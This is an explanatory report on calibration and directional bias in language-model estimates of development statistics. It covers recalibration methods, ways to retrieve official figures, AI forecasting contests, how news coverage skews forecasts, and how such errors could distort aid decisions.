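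The general name for this approach is multicalibration, which means forecasts are calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines a group's error as the squared gap between forecast and observed frequency at each forecast value, weighted by how often the model gives that value. A tester could use four groups: good outcomes, bad outcomes, health, and poor countries.

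The main difficulty is collecting enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference in the example, a tester would need about 80 questions of each kind, all with forecasts near 70% and known outcomes. Someone also has to label each outcome as good or bad, and many events, such as one party winning an election, are neither.

### Three ways to recalibrate a forecast

Platt scaling passes every forecast through the same smooth curve:

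corrected forecast = σ(A × original forecast + B)

The corrected forecast is σ(Ap + B), where p is the original forecast and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds into a probability. A controls how far apart the corrected forecasts are, and B moves them all up or down. A and B are set to the values that make the known outcomes most probable. For example, if a model's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time and its 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time, A is about 3.47 and B is about −1.73. A forecast of 70% then becomes 67%.

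Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it doesn't assume a smooth curve. It sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and calculates how often each level came true. Wherever a higher level came true less often than a lower one, it merges the two and uses their average. Suppose equal numbers of 60%, 70% and 80% forecasts came true 55%, 75% and 65% of the time. The method corrects the 60% forecasts to 55%, and both the 70% and 80% forecasts to 70%.

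Platt scaling and isotonic regression need only past forecasts and their outcomes. Platt scaling estimates two numbers, so it can work with less data. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors but is more likely to fit noise. Neither method uses the question's wording, so both treat forecasts of good and bad outcomes alike unless the tester fits the method to each kind separately.

The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator does read the question. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built it from a small language model with about a billion parameters. It works as follows:

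1. A large model gives its forecast for a question.
2. The calibrator reads the question and that forecast.
3. It produces a distribution over the event's possible probabilities, made by mixing five beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1).
4. The average of the distribution becomes the corrected forecast, and its spread shows how uncertain the calibrator is.

In training, the calibrator learns from outcomes and human forecasts of the same events. An outcome is only a yes or a no, so it reveals little about the distribution's spread. For example, Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both average 60%, so a single outcome fits them equally well, although the second is much wider. Human forecasts help tell them apart, because agreement among forecasters suggests a narrow distribution.

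Training the calibrator takes far more data than the simpler methods. Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, used another 1,917 to choose its settings, and tested it on 1,614 later ones. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
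| Claude's own | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.129 | 0.038 | 0.724 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
| Human forecasters' average | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both. Ranking is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

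All three methods removed most of Claude's calibration error. Platt scaling and isotonic regression hardly affected the ranking, because they never put a lower forecast above a higher one. Human forecasters had a larger calibration error than the corrected models but a far better Brier score, because they were much better at telling which events would happen. (They may also have had later information, since Polymarket's prices keep moving until a question closes.)

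These figures don't show whether any of the methods made Claude less pessimistic, because the calibration error pools good and bad outcomes. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator could in principle learn to raise forecasts of good outcomes and lower those of bad ones. To find out whether it did, someone would have to label the outcome in each test question as good or bad and draw a separate calibration curve for each group.

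The calibrator could also learn pessimism from the human forecasters. As a stress test, Dai and colleagues added 10 points to every human forecast in the training data, and the calibration error for Claude rose from 0.036 to 0.109. Subtracting 10 points lowered the error slightly, to 0.030. They call the raised forecasts "optimistic" and the lowered ones "pessimistic", but a higher probability is only optimistic if the event is good. Subtracting points probably helped because 83% of the test events didn't happen, so almost any change that lowers forecasts improves the score.

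A correction can also fail on new kinds of questions. On 3,208 questions from another site, Kalshi, Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 0.059. Most of the questions used to develop these corrections were about politics, business and the economy. Only about 5% of the main dataset was about health, biology, energy or the environment, so a correction for forecasts of child mortality would need its own data.

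### Ranges for quantities

For a quantity such as the poverty rate, a tester can ask the model for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The share of such ranges that do contain the true figure is called coverage, and it will be about 90% if the model is well calibrated.

The ranges that models give for their estimates are often much too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small commercial models on rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. On average, ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time. Asking for more certainty barely improved accuracy. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time, and its 99% ranges did so 64% of the time.

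Epstein and colleagues fixed the coverage with a method called conformal prediction. It starts with questions whose answers are known and measures how far each answer falls outside the model's range (negative if the answer is inside). It then widens every new range at both ends by one of these distances. With 99 questions and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th smallest. This works for any model, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. A 99% range needs at least 99 questions with known answers, while a 90% range needs only nine, though more would make the widening less erratic.

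Widening a model's range doesn't correct a directional error. Suppose a model estimates that the extreme poverty rate is between 20% and 30%, when the true figure is about 10%. Extending the range by 11 points at each end gives 9% to 41%, which includes the true figure, but its midpoint is still 25%.

To detect a directional error, a tester should count how often the true value is better than everything in the model's range and, separately, how often it is worse. For well-calibrated 90% ranges, each should happen about 5% of the time. If most of the misses are on the better side, the ranges need to shift toward better outcomes as well as widen. For example, if a model's estimates are too pessimistic by about 0.6 in log-odds, the tester can subtract 0.6 from the log-odds of each estimate of a problem and add 0.6 to the log-odds of each estimate of a benefit. An estimate that 17% of people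 have a problem becomes 10%, and an estimate that 80% get a benefit becomes 88%.

The tester has to calculate that 0.6 from other indicators with known values, but a model may have memorised the famous ones, and its errors on those reveal little about its errors on obscure ones. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, solved this problem by calculating 178 statistics that probably nobody had published. They filtered public data on Americans' health, start-up funding and jobs by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One of the statistics is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood.

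Renda and colleagues then gave the statistics to six models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Llama 3.1. Each model had to give a probability distribution for the true value instead of a single number. This distribution is called a prior because it describes what the model expects before seeing any data. The standard prompt asked for the distribution's parameters directly. Other versions asked for an average and a standard deviation, or for five percentiles, such as a value with only a 5% chance of being too high. Neither the choice of prompt nor the other settings they tried made much difference to accuracy or calibration.

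They found that a model's prior was worth about five samples from the real data, meaning its estimate was about as good as the average from five people, companies or job adverts picked at random. Five is so few that if 10% of a population is poor, a random sample of five people will include nobody poor 59% of the time.

The value of o4-mini's prior depended on the subject. The prior was closer to the truth than five samples in 74% of cases on health, but in only 37% on jobs. Against 30 samples, these figures fell to 38% and 9%. A weak prior can still be useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues found that combining the prior with five samples beat using the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

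*OpenEstimate* also tests for direction. Renda and colleagues divided each distribution into four parts to which the model gave equal probability, so the truth should fall in the lowest part 25% of the time. It fell there more often for every group of models, so the models tended to overestimate. But overestimating salaries is optimistic and overestimating cholesterol is usually pessimistic, so this looks more like a general tendency to overestimate than like pessimism. To separate the two, a tester could sort the statistics by whether a higher value is good or bad, as with forecasts.

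### Looking up the official figure

A model can look up a statistical agency's published figures instead of estimating them, but it may still get them wrong. In *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), International Monetary Fund researchers asked ChatGPT for the G7 countries' growth rates from the Fund's latest *World Economic Outlook*. According to Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026), it was right 34% of the time when they repeated the request in one conversation and 17% when they started a new conversation each time. Only 14% of the answers were correct when they uploaded the publication, though they tried this just five times.

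Tebrake and colleagues recommend that the model not produce the number itself. In their system, the model turns the user's question into a query to the agency's database, which returns the published figure.

*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that Google's earlier DataGemma system used this idea with Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics. In retrieval interleaved generation, a specially trained model writes a short query beside each statistic in its answer. Other software looks up the figure in Data Commons and shows it next to the model's own, so the user can compare them. In retrieval augmented generation, a model breaks the user's question into several queries. The system fetches the matching tables and gives them to a larger model, which writes the answer.

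The interleaved version raised the share of correct statistics from 5–17%, depending on the model, to about 58%. When given the tables, the larger model quoted 99% of figures correctly. However, it used statistics from Data Commons in only 24–29% of its answers to the 101 test questions, often because the database lacked the data or the system wrote a poor query. Data Commons also has far fewer statistics for countries outside the United States, especially poorer ones, so it would help least with the countries for which the models in *WorldBench* made the largest errors.

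Even when the figures were correct, 6–20% of the conclusions the larger model drew from the tables were wrong, and another 4–22% had no support in the data. For example, it took a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families. A model could likewise look up the right poverty rate and still draw too gloomy a conclusion.

Newer systems mostly use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets different AI models use the same outside tools. Google released a Data Commons server for the protocol in September 2025, as Shah (2025) announced in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*. Google has also run a free online version since February 2026, according to Moscoe's *Access public data insights faster* (2026). At a webinar in April 2026, the OECD and the statistical agencies of India and Mexico gave talks on such servers and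 on using AI to publish statistics, according to *MCP Servers for Statistics, Poverty Prediction and Data Quality* (2026).

In a pilot by the US General Services Administration, described in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues built such servers for a set of local health statistics and a database of government spending. For example, to look up how many adults in a county visited the dentist in 2018, the model sends the server the year, the county and a code for dental visits, and the server returns the figure. The servers raised accuracy from 18% to 95%.

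Without a server, ChatGPT often used the wrong year's health data, because the 2024 release contains data from 2022. For government spending, it often relied on news articles and other secondary sources with outdated numbers. When Mendoza and colleagues pasted the right data into the prompt, ChatGPT answered correctly nearly every time, so its main difficulty was finding the data. But a server can make a model too confident. On questions the spending server didn't cover, the model sometimes misused the available tools and gave a wrong answer where it had previously given none.

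Errors can also go unnoticed when a model writes its own program to fetch the data. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty tasks using data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It got 27.8% of them exactly right. Giving it a description of the dataset's codes and units raised this to 51.1%, and also allowing up to three attempts raised it to 76.7%. Telling the model what had gone wrong worked no better than letting it try again. Even then, about one in five programs that ran without an error gave a wrong answer, for example in the wrong unit.

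A separate program can check that the model copied the figure correctly. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), from the World Bank, describes such a program. The model has to mark every number it takes from the Bank's data, and the program compares each with the original and flags any mismatch. This catches a changed digit, but not a number looked up under the wrong indicator.

A model can also search the news to learn about events after its training cut-off, but the forecasting studies found that models give recent news too much weight compared with long trends. News searches could therefore bring back the tilt that the official figures were meant to remove. A general web search may retrieve news even when the user wants statistics. A World Bank paper for the UN Statistical Commission points out that AI systems often take official figures from secondary sources, including news, and may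 miss the latest estimates. To avoid this, a developer has to connect the model directly to the statistics.

### Which remedy fits which cause?

| Remedy | Missing knowledge | Old figures | Rescaling | Pessimistic tilt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official statistics | Fixes it, if the figure exists | Fix it, if the database is current | Avoid it, because the model doesn't estimate | Fix the figure, but not forecasts or conclusions |
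| One calibration curve for all forecasts | Makes the model less confident | Little help | Can undo it | Can miss it completely |
| Separate curves for good and bad outcomes | Make the model less confident | Can make some errors worse | Can undo it | Can remove it |
| Wider ranges | Show the uncertainty | Only hide the error | Don't move the estimate | Don't move the estimate |
| News | Sometimes helps | Helps with recent events | Little help | May increase it |

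The wrong correction can make estimates worse. The rescaling model in the earlier example gave an estimate of 20% for a problem that affects 10% of people, and 60% for one that affects 70%. A tester who checked only the rare problem would conclude that the model was too pessimistic by 0.81 in log-odds. Subtracting that from both estimates would correct the rare problem but turn 60% into 40%, much further from the true 70%. Correcting for rescaling requires moving estimates away from the middle. If rescaling has halved the log-odds of every estimate, doubling them will restore the true values.

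Current data would correct a model's outdated figures, whether they are too high or too low. Lowering all of the model's estimates would improve an outdated figure for extreme poverty, which has fallen, but worsen one for food insecurity, which has risen.

Warning a model about its bias, as Cho and Koshiyama did with GPT-5.4, takes less work than any of these remedies. But a warning contains no new data, so the tester can't tell the model how much to adjust its answers without first measuring the direction and size of the error.

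## What follows for forecasts and policy advice?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's FutureEval contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.935), and a year earlier it was 20 points. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of bot matters a lot. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

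ForecastBench, another running contest, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. The rival firm Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, a weakness the institute acknowledges. *The Copier Line* makes a different criticism, that forecasters can see the market's price on questions from prediction markets. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A ministry asking a model to forecast a country's child mortality in 2031 would have no market price to give it.

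Neither contest's published breakdown separates good outcomes from bad ones, so the results don't show whether the forecasts lean pessimistic. Metaculus divides its spring 2026 results by question type, with the bots ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones. The Forecasting Research Institute separates market questions from questions that a computer generates from data series. Some of those series come from ACLED, a project that records armed conflict, but the July results don't list conflict separately.

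Good overall accuracy could therefore hide a bias on the subjects that matter most to an aid ministry. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a similar pattern in human crowds, based on about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated overall, but systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. Contest questions also don't represent the world's problems well, because forecasting sites favour topics that interest competitive forecasters, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. Typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public.

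### Why trends are different from events

For a slow-moving indicator, the past series is usually a much better guide than the news. Suppose a forecaster has two independent estimates of next year's poverty rate, one from the trend and one from reading the news. If neither is biased, the best combination gives the news this weight:

weight on news = (trend error)² / ((trend error)² + (news error)²)

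If the trend gives an estimate of 10%, with a typical error of 0.3 points, and the news gives 15%, with a typical error of 3 points, the news should get a weight of about 1%, which makes the combined forecast 10.05%. A model that weighted the two equally would answer 12.5%, even if everything it had read was true.

The news deserves far more weight than usual when a trend is about to break. If war has just started in the country, the trend might also miss by 3 points, and the news and the trend should then get equal weight. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that announcements and outbreak reports can change the outlook before any effect appears in the data. Their survey also cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. So a language model may be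 most useful for spotting when a trend will break, with a simpler method used to extend the trend.

Metaculus gives its own bots some protection against overreacting by telling them in their prompt to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This works well for events, where the status quo is that nothing happens, but "status quo" is ambiguous for an indicator. If child mortality has fallen by 3% a year for two decades, the status quo could mean that mortality stays at its current level or that it keeps falling. A model that chose the first meaning would be too pessimistic.

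Long-range forecasts can take decades to score. *Long range subjective probability* scores answers to questions about national borders and nuclear weapons that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project asked in 1988 and 1997, and some of the outcomes weren't known until 2022. Forecasts one or two years ahead are quicker to check, but revisions to the data can be as large as the change being forecast. This year the World Bank revised the extreme poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, as much as it projects the rate will fall between 2024 and 2026.

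### What news does to a forecast

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, which found that models overweight recent news, also measured how often the news helped. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered 150 yes/no questions from 2025, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. The table averages the accuracy figures that the paper lists for the four models.

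| Subject | Without news | With news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

There were only 25 questions on each subject, so the drop in geopolitics could be noise. The examples are more informative about the direction of the errors. A model correctly answered "no" when asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on a certain day, but switched to "yes" after reading about record highs. It made the same switch on whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150%, after reading that they were likely to rise. The first error was optimistic and the second, for most people, pessimistic, but in both cases the model moved toward predicting the event in the headlines.

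*The Corroboration Illusion* found the same movement on average in a larger test of 500 questions, of which 15% turned out "yes". Without news, a small Qwen model gave "yes" an average probability of 33%, already too high. With real news articles, the average rose to 49% and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. Answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127. The articles helped the model slightly in telling likely events from unlikely ones, but the harm from the general rise in its forecasts outweighed this benefit.

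The paper calls this lean toward "yes" an optimism bias, but officials who worry about famine, epidemics and war tend to ask whether those things will happen, and on such questions the lean makes forecasts too pessimistic. An agency could therefore get pessimistic forecasts because of how it phrases its questions, even if the model has no underlying pessimism.

Some of the effect is avoidable. A system prompt that stressed base rates lowered the average forecast with news from 49% to 39%, although that version also used fewer articles. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each article and one made without any, also improved the Brier score, to 0.222. These models had only seven or eight billion parameters. Stronger ones probably handle news better, and the twelve best of Metaculus's own bots in spring 2026 all used a news service. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports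 that switching search providers made no clear difference, but this doesn't show how the bots would have done without news.

### Forecasting deaths in war

News coverage and development forecasts overlap most on armed conflict, but that coverage is uneven. *Invisible Conflicts* counted English-language articles per conflict event in 22 countries and found a 224-fold gap between the most and least covered.

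Extra evidence made GPT-4o raise more alarms, most of them false. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* reports that in 120 cases from heavily covered countries, the model missed all five escalations without the extra evidence and caught three with it. Only 11% of its alarms with the evidence were right, which implies about 27 alarms. That is better than chance, since 27 random alarms would catch about one escalation. Still, the paper also reports that a simple logistic regression on recent data outperformed the language models.

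*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama 2 could predict monthly deaths in five countries between 2020 and 2024. The models worked either from memory alone or with the help of a news summary, scores for the tone of the coverage and twelve weeks of death counts. The added information cut GPT-4's average error for Iran from 176 deaths to 97, but raised it for Somalia from 326 to 363 and hardly changed it for Sudan.

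The reported improvement for Israel, from 218 to 94, is doubtful. The paper lists the same scores for GPT-4 with the extra information as for Llama without it, which looks like a copying mistake. GPT-4's scores for Ethiopia are also identical in both versions. Even the reliable scores don't show whether the models predicted too many deaths or too few. The models received the news and the death counts together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

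Statistical systems can overpredict violence too, so a pessimistic conflict forecast needn't come from pessimistic text. VIEWS, a forecasting system from the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares along the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. Only seven squares had that many deaths. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares the forecast to a blur that spreads the previous year's deaths over neighbouring areas. The paper promotes a rival method, which predicted eight squares, so the example may be selective. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) finds a similar limit in its own models, which predict where people will die better than when.

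News is most valuable for forecasting conflict where past deaths don't indicate the risk. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* cites work in which news text helped predict outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful countries. An agency that removed all news from its forecasts to avoid pessimism would lose that signal.

### What chatbots get wrong when they read the news

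Officials are more likely to use a chatbot than to enter a forecasting contest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reports in six languages. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right and the worst, GPT-4o mini, 69%. Accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average in a smaller test where the chatbots had to write their own answers.

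Most of the errors came from failing to find the right source. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the chatbots failed to find relevant material in 39% of the errors, and in another 33% they answered from a source on the same topic with different facts. For example, a BBC Hindi report put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. When the chatbots found the right article, they nearly always read it correctly.

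A chatbot could easily make the same substitution with a development statistic, using a figure for another year or poverty line in an answer that looks well sourced. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% against 89–91% for the other services, and for Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. So a ministry asking about a district in Bihar might get answers based on foreign coverage of India. The audit doesn't report whether the errors made the world look better or worse.

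False assumptions in the question lowered accuracy more. When the researchers changed one detail of a real story, such as who had said something, the scores of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still gave the right answer only 55% of the time.

This matters for pessimism because people's misperceptions get into their questions. Someone who believes that child mortality is rising may ask "Why is child mortality rising?" A chatbot that accepts the premise will list plausible reasons, and the user will leave more certain of the mistake. The risk may be smaller for global trends than for the altered news stories in the audit, because models have more training data on global trends. Asking "How has child mortality changed since 2015?" avoids the false premise.

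### How an error could change an aid decision

*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) reports that governments and aid workers in societies affected by conflict already rely on AI models, and that there is no established way to check whether the answers do harm. They also receive statistical forecasts. *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*, on ReliefWeb, a United Nations site for humanitarian workers, reports VIEWS forecasts that rank Ukraine, Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria highest for battle deaths.

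To see how a directional error could matter, suppose an aid ministry funds clinics in a country where child mortality fell from 80 to 60 deaths per 1,000 births over the past ten years. The ministry will renew the programme if it expects a rate of 55 or lower in five years, and otherwise spend the money elsewhere. If mortality keeps falling by the same percentage each year, the rate will be about 52.

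A model biased toward pessimism projects 58, so the ministry concludes that progress has stalled and closes clinics that were working. Writers such as the Roslings worry about this kind of mistake. They argue that people who don't recognize progress can't identify what caused it.

Suppose instead that another donor has pulled out, half the hospitals have shut, and the rate is heading for 65. A model that extends the old trend still projects 52, so the ministry renews the programme unchanged when it should be sending emergency help. Recent reversals in food insecurity show that trends do break like this. News would have helped here, because reports of closed hospitals appear long before the mortality survey.

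The effect of an error depends on the ministry's rule for allocating aid. If the ministry gave money to the countries with the worst prospects, instead of those making progress, the gloomy projection of 58 would bring the country more aid. Equal pessimism about every country might then do little harm. Suppose the ministry divides $100 million between two countries in proportion to their expected numbers of poor people, which are really 4 million and 6 million. If the model overstates both numbers by 50%, the split is still $40 million and $60 million. If it overstates only the second, that country gets about $69 million. Uneven errors are a realistic worry, since the models in *WorldBench* were less accurate about poorer countries.

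Pessimism is often the safer mistake in aid, because an unnecessary shipment of food costs less than a famine. But acting early is worthwhile only when the probability of the disaster is above C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss it would prevent. If acting costs $2 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, the threshold is 20%.

| True probability | Forecast | What the ministry does | Expected cost of the error |
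| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | Acts when it shouldn't | $1 million |
| 30% | 15% | Waits when it should act | $1 million |
| 40% | 60% | Acts, as it should | None |

A larger preventable loss, L, lowers the threshold for acting because missed disasters then do much more harm than false alarms. But aid budgets are limited, so each false alarm takes money from other uses. If only 11% of alarms are right, as with GPT-4o in the heavily covered countries, responding to all of them is worthwhile only when the preventable loss is at least nine times the cost of responding. Lowering the threshold openly is also better than relying on a pessimistic model, because officials can change a threshold they know about. If they don't know the model is pessimistic, they may also add a safety margin of their own.

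Policy also needs conditional forecasts, such as what child mortality will be if the ministry does or doesn't renew the programme. A constant bias matters less here. If a model overestimates deaths by six in both cases, predicting 58 with the programme and 66 without it, the difference of eight is still right. Pessimism about whether programmes work would be more dangerous, because it would shrink the predicted difference. Alexander lists conditional questions among those for which AI's forecasting ability is still unproven. They are also hard to score, since the ministry will see only one of the two outcomes.

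A simple precaution is to ask the model for the forecast twice, once from the official series alone and once with the news added. If the forecasts differ, the model should identify the event that justifies the change and explain how it would affect the indicator. News that half the hospitals have closed would justify abandoning a trend, but ten articles about the same hospital would not. A person should still make the decision. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argues in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that predictive tools should take her "up to the point of decision" and no further.

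### Can a chatbot correct its user?

If models know global trends better than the public does, talking to one might make people less pessimistic. The best-known evidence that chatbots can change mistaken beliefs comes from a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which about 2,200 Americans talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A wrong idea of the poverty rate may be easier to correct, since few people are strongly attached to it, but it could also return more easily as people keep reading the news.

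Chatbots can also persuade people of things that are wrong. Suzgun and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which conversations with chatbots shifted political attitudes, mainly through arguments packed with information. The methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A minister who is persuaded by a dense, confident briefing on poverty therefore still has little evidence that its numbers are right.
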